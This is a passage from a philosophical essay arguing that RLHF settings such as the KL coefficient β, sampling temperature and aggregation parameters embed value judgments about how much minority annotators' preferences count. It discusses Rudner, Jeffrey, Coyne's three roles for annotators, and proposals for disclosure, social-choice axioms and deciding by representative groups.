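Rudner's threshold applies here too. A developer who lowers β acts as if the minority were mistaken, and m measures how bad it is to be wrong about that. Suppose f is 30%. For someone who thinks a wrong answer is three times as bad as a withheld one, the threshold is 25% and β = 0.1 is the right choice, but for someone who thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and it is the wrong choice. Better data could make f more accurate but could not determine the ratio of m to w. Someone might set m to zero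 because majority rule satisfies more users than a lottery does, but that is also a view about what the minority is owed.

Jeffrey would advise the developer to publish the probabilities and let other people make the trade-off. A reward model comes close to this, because with b̂ = 1 its scores translate into predicted vote shares. But users receive finished text, which the developer can't produce without choosing some β. The nervous speaker and the person asking about boiling points use the same model, with the same β built into its parameters.

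Jeffrey's reply therefore doesn't help a developer who has to ship a single value of β. His example counts against shipping one value, since a single verdict on the vaccine creates "an unnecessary conflict" between the physician and the veterinarian. Jeffrey also allowed a separate decision for each use, which here would mean several models or several values of β. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion on related grounds, relying on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results and on the difference between private and public decisions.

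### What the judges are there to do

The weight a minority's votes deserve also depends on why the designers consulted the annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may overrule them. In the second, evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't know, either a fact or the opinions of a community. In the third, authority, they decide on the public's behalf. Coyne argues that authority requires a random or representative sample, and probably a company that agrees to be bound by the result.

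Coyne applies these roles to recruitment, instructions, quality checks and aggregation. They also have fairly direct consequences for the coefficients.

| Role of the judges | What a dissenting vote means | Settings this supports | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The judge probably misapplied the designers' view | Low β or low T | Tone |
| Evidence about facts | The judge is probably mistaken | Low β or low T, with b̂ fitted to questions whose answers are known | Medication doses |
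| Evidence about a community | Opinion is divided, which is what the designers want to know | b̂ · β = 1 and T = 1, if the reference policy is even | Offensive language |
| Authority | A member of the public disagrees | Whatever rule the public has reason to accept, possibly with a low τ | Political controversy |

Amplifying the majority view is easiest to defend when judges provide evidence about facts. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. When judges hold authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, but Coyne notes that it is easier to justify if people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. A group that is in the minority on most questions has little chance of this, and a low β on every prompt makes its position worse.

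Coyne thinks tone is mainly the company's business, because the company owns the product and outsiders have no standing. On that view, the 27 judges who wanted blunt advice have no grounds for complaint if the model never gives it. This seems right for the wording of a greeting, but it is less convincing when the user is panicking, since the tone may affect whether the advice helps.

A single β applies equally to all these questions. Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with its own annotators and rules. Each pipeline could also have its own β. This would take more computing power, and someone would still have to weigh the pipelines against one another. Coyne suggests assigning that decision to one of the three roles as well, but someone would have to choose which role.

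Unclear roles can also distort the votes. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". According to Coyne, this left it unclear whether to follow company policy, their own judgment or community standards. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, a low estimate of b may reflect vague instructions as well as careless judges.

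### Discretion when principles conflict

Developers can try to limit such disagreement by writing down principles, but principles sometimes conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the freedom this gives annotators "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. They took 21 principles, including being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and asked GPT-4o which of two answers each principle favoured. In two publicly available safety datasets, the principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs, and on the rest they either agreed or favoured neither answer.

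The researchers then ranked the principles by how often the annotators sided with each one in a conflict, using the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model with principles in place of answers. Reward models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. Two language models trained with such reward models differed from the annotators on 44% and 71% of the pairs, about as much as before that training. The reward models had learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models didn't acquire them through reinforcement learning. The test may exaggerate this failure, because small models had to compare answers rather than write them. One of the models went against the principles about two-thirds of the time even when the principles agreed with each other.

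When the principles agreed, human annotators also went against them 29% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. GPT-4o decided what the principles implied, and an annotator may have had a good reason that the principles didn't cover.

A developer who scores each principle and then chooses the weights and τ resolves all conflicts between principles in advance, including those nobody has thought of yet, while an annotator resolves them one at a time. Buyl and colleagues point out that courts develop precedents slowly, which leaves time for review, whereas a model can repeat a choice across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases it.

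### Objections

Some of these numbers only or mainly keep training stable, so engineers may object to calling them value judgments. The penalty in Kaddour's string-reversal experiment limited the size of each step but not where training could end. β also mainly stabilizes training when a program checks the answers and only accuracy matters. But when people supply the votes and the reference policy is frozen, β changes the policy that training aims at. Stability may rule out some values of β, but if training runs smoothly at both 0.05 and 0.5, it gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, Google's warning that a low T can cause looping is no reason to choose 1 over 1.2. Stability can't justify a choice of b̂, or of τ when it combines the scores of different groups, because neither stabilizes training.

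Another objection, that the scale of these numbers is arbitrary, is only partly right. The scale of b̂ or β alone is arbitrary because only their product affects the policy when votes are pooled, and τ means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the scores. But once the scores and votes are fixed, these numbers determine how often a minority gets its answer, which isn't arbitrary. The objection doesn't apply to T, which acts on probabilities and leaves them unchanged at T = 1 in every model. Rescaling can also have real effects. Gans points out that multiplying a training loss by a constant doesn't change the ideal answer, but does change how strongly the loss counts against other controls, such as penalties for complexity.

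Developers can also defend a setting by saying that they tested several values and kept the best. Testing can settle which b̂ predicts choices best, or how cautious τ should be with an ensemble, but not how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Sterkenburg, a philosopher who studies machine learning, warns that some arguments that algorithms are value-laden are "too quick" because they overlook purely epistemic reasons for design choices, but still concludes that other values enter when designers put those reasons into practice.

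A team can choose β with an objective test, but the result depends on which test it picks. Suppose the team uses the 73 votes for the warm answer and the 27 for the blunt one. If it measures how many users get the answer they like, it will choose a β near zero, because giving everyone the majority's answer satisfies more users than a lottery would. If it measures how closely the model's answers match the votes, it will choose β = 1.

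Data and written guidelines often matter more than β or T. The choice of annotators and their instructions can change which answer wins, while β mostly changes the margin. An auditor with only a day should probably start with the annotators' instructions. T also matters less when training has used a very low β, because no usable temperature then makes much difference. But a smaller influence can still involve a value judgment. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* criticizes the assumption that values affect only the data and the decisions people make with the results, because that assumption leaves out the design choices in between. These influences also interact. In the earlier example of an accurate and a flattering answer, a low β greatly magnified the effect of a change in weights.

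The most serious objection is that every setting, even the random seed, affects some answers, so calling a setting a value judgment tells us nothing. A useful definition therefore has to require that the choice depend on which people or errors should count for more and, as in Douglas's argument, that the person choosing be able to foresee the consequences. A random seed fails this test because nobody can predict whom seed 17 will favour compared with seed 18. A learning rate usually fails too, but it can pass when β is zero, because it then helps determine how far the votes can move the model.

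Whether choosing a setting is a value judgment therefore depends on what the setting does in a particular system. Choosing T is not always one. T is an ordinary tuning parameter in a program that extracts dates from invoices, but in a chatbot that tells millions of people how to reduce inequality, it affects which opinions they encounter. The case for calling the choice a value judgment is strongest for τ when it combines groups, because its purpose there is to set how much one group's loss counts against another's gain.

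### Making the choice explicit

The easiest proposal to carry out is to publish the reason along with the number. Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, and Buyl and colleagues want model documentation to include measures of discretion. A useful note on β might state that an answer preferred by 55% of judges appears 88% of the time, and that the team accepted this because it considered wrong answers worse than lost variety. To write such a note, a company has to measure the effect and perhaps reveal details it would rather keep secret. It could also invent a reason for a number it had copied.

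Disclosure may also come too late. *Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* argues that reporting values afterwards works for decisions about how to formulate a problem, but not for those involving inductive risk. Users who learn that a company ranked the errors differently than they would can't change the β of a finished model. Even stating values in advance offers limited help against specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective but defeats the objective's purpose.

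Developers could instead choose an aggregation rule by its axioms, such as the requirement that a unanimous preference must win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes axioms as a language for specifying training objectives and auditing the results. People can debate such an axiom without having heard of τ. However, attractive axioms often contradict one another, so someone has to give one up. Some axioms can also only be approximated in training, and the approximation may fail unnoticed. When neural networks design auctions, for instance, training often penalizes the most that a bidder could gain by lying. A program estimates this gain by searching for profitable lies, and if the search is weak, a flawed auction appears to give bidders no reason to lie. Axioms also don't determine β and T unless one of them specifies how often a minority should get its answer.

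Gans's proposal to apply preferences after training is closest to Jeffrey's. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a draft answer is acceptable, and the operator assigns a loss of 3 to showing a bad answer and 2 to withholding a good one. The operator should then show drafts rated at least 60%. If an accurate filter rates half the drafts at 70% and the other half at 30%, the operator shows the better half, for an average loss of 0.75 per draft. If the developer builds the losses into training instead, the usual controls on complexity may pull the estimates together, perhaps to 55% and 45%. Both are below 60%, so the operator shows nothing, and the average loss rises to 1.

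For a whole language model, this approach means generating many answers and selecting among them. If the reference policy is evenly split, a 95% chance of at least one blunt answer takes 10 attempts at β = 1 but more than 60,000 at β = 0.1. A real choice at deployment is therefore possible only if training has preserved the alternatives. Gans accepts that building preferences into the model can be better when there is no time to generate many answers, and suggests a larger KL coefficient as the cautious option. A larger coefficient limits the damage from a wrong reward but gives more weight to the reference policy.

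Users also have to choose well. Gans cites a 2023 study in which many radiologists overrode well-calibrated AI probabilities with less accurate judgments of their own.

The remaining proposal is to let the affected people decide. Coyne describes two methods. Jury learning models each annotator separately and lets a practitioner choose which groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles. Representative groups cost more than ordinary crowdworkers. Few people could vote sensibly on β, so organizers would have to ask something like how often a model should give an answer that 27% of people prefer, and the wording could sway the result. Neither method removes the developer's discretion, since a practitioner still picks the jury. The principles can also conflict, as the 21 that Buyl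 and colleagues took from the starting list for Collective Constitutional AI often did.

Coyne also warns that a company may claim public authority for its model while keeping control, for instance by removing annotators who disagree with its staff. The company would then appear to share the blame for harms that remain its own responsibility. A coefficient could have a similar effect. If a company held a representative vote that split 55 to 45 and then trained with β = 0.01, it could truthfully say that it had consulted everyone, but the model would almost never give the answer that 45% chose.
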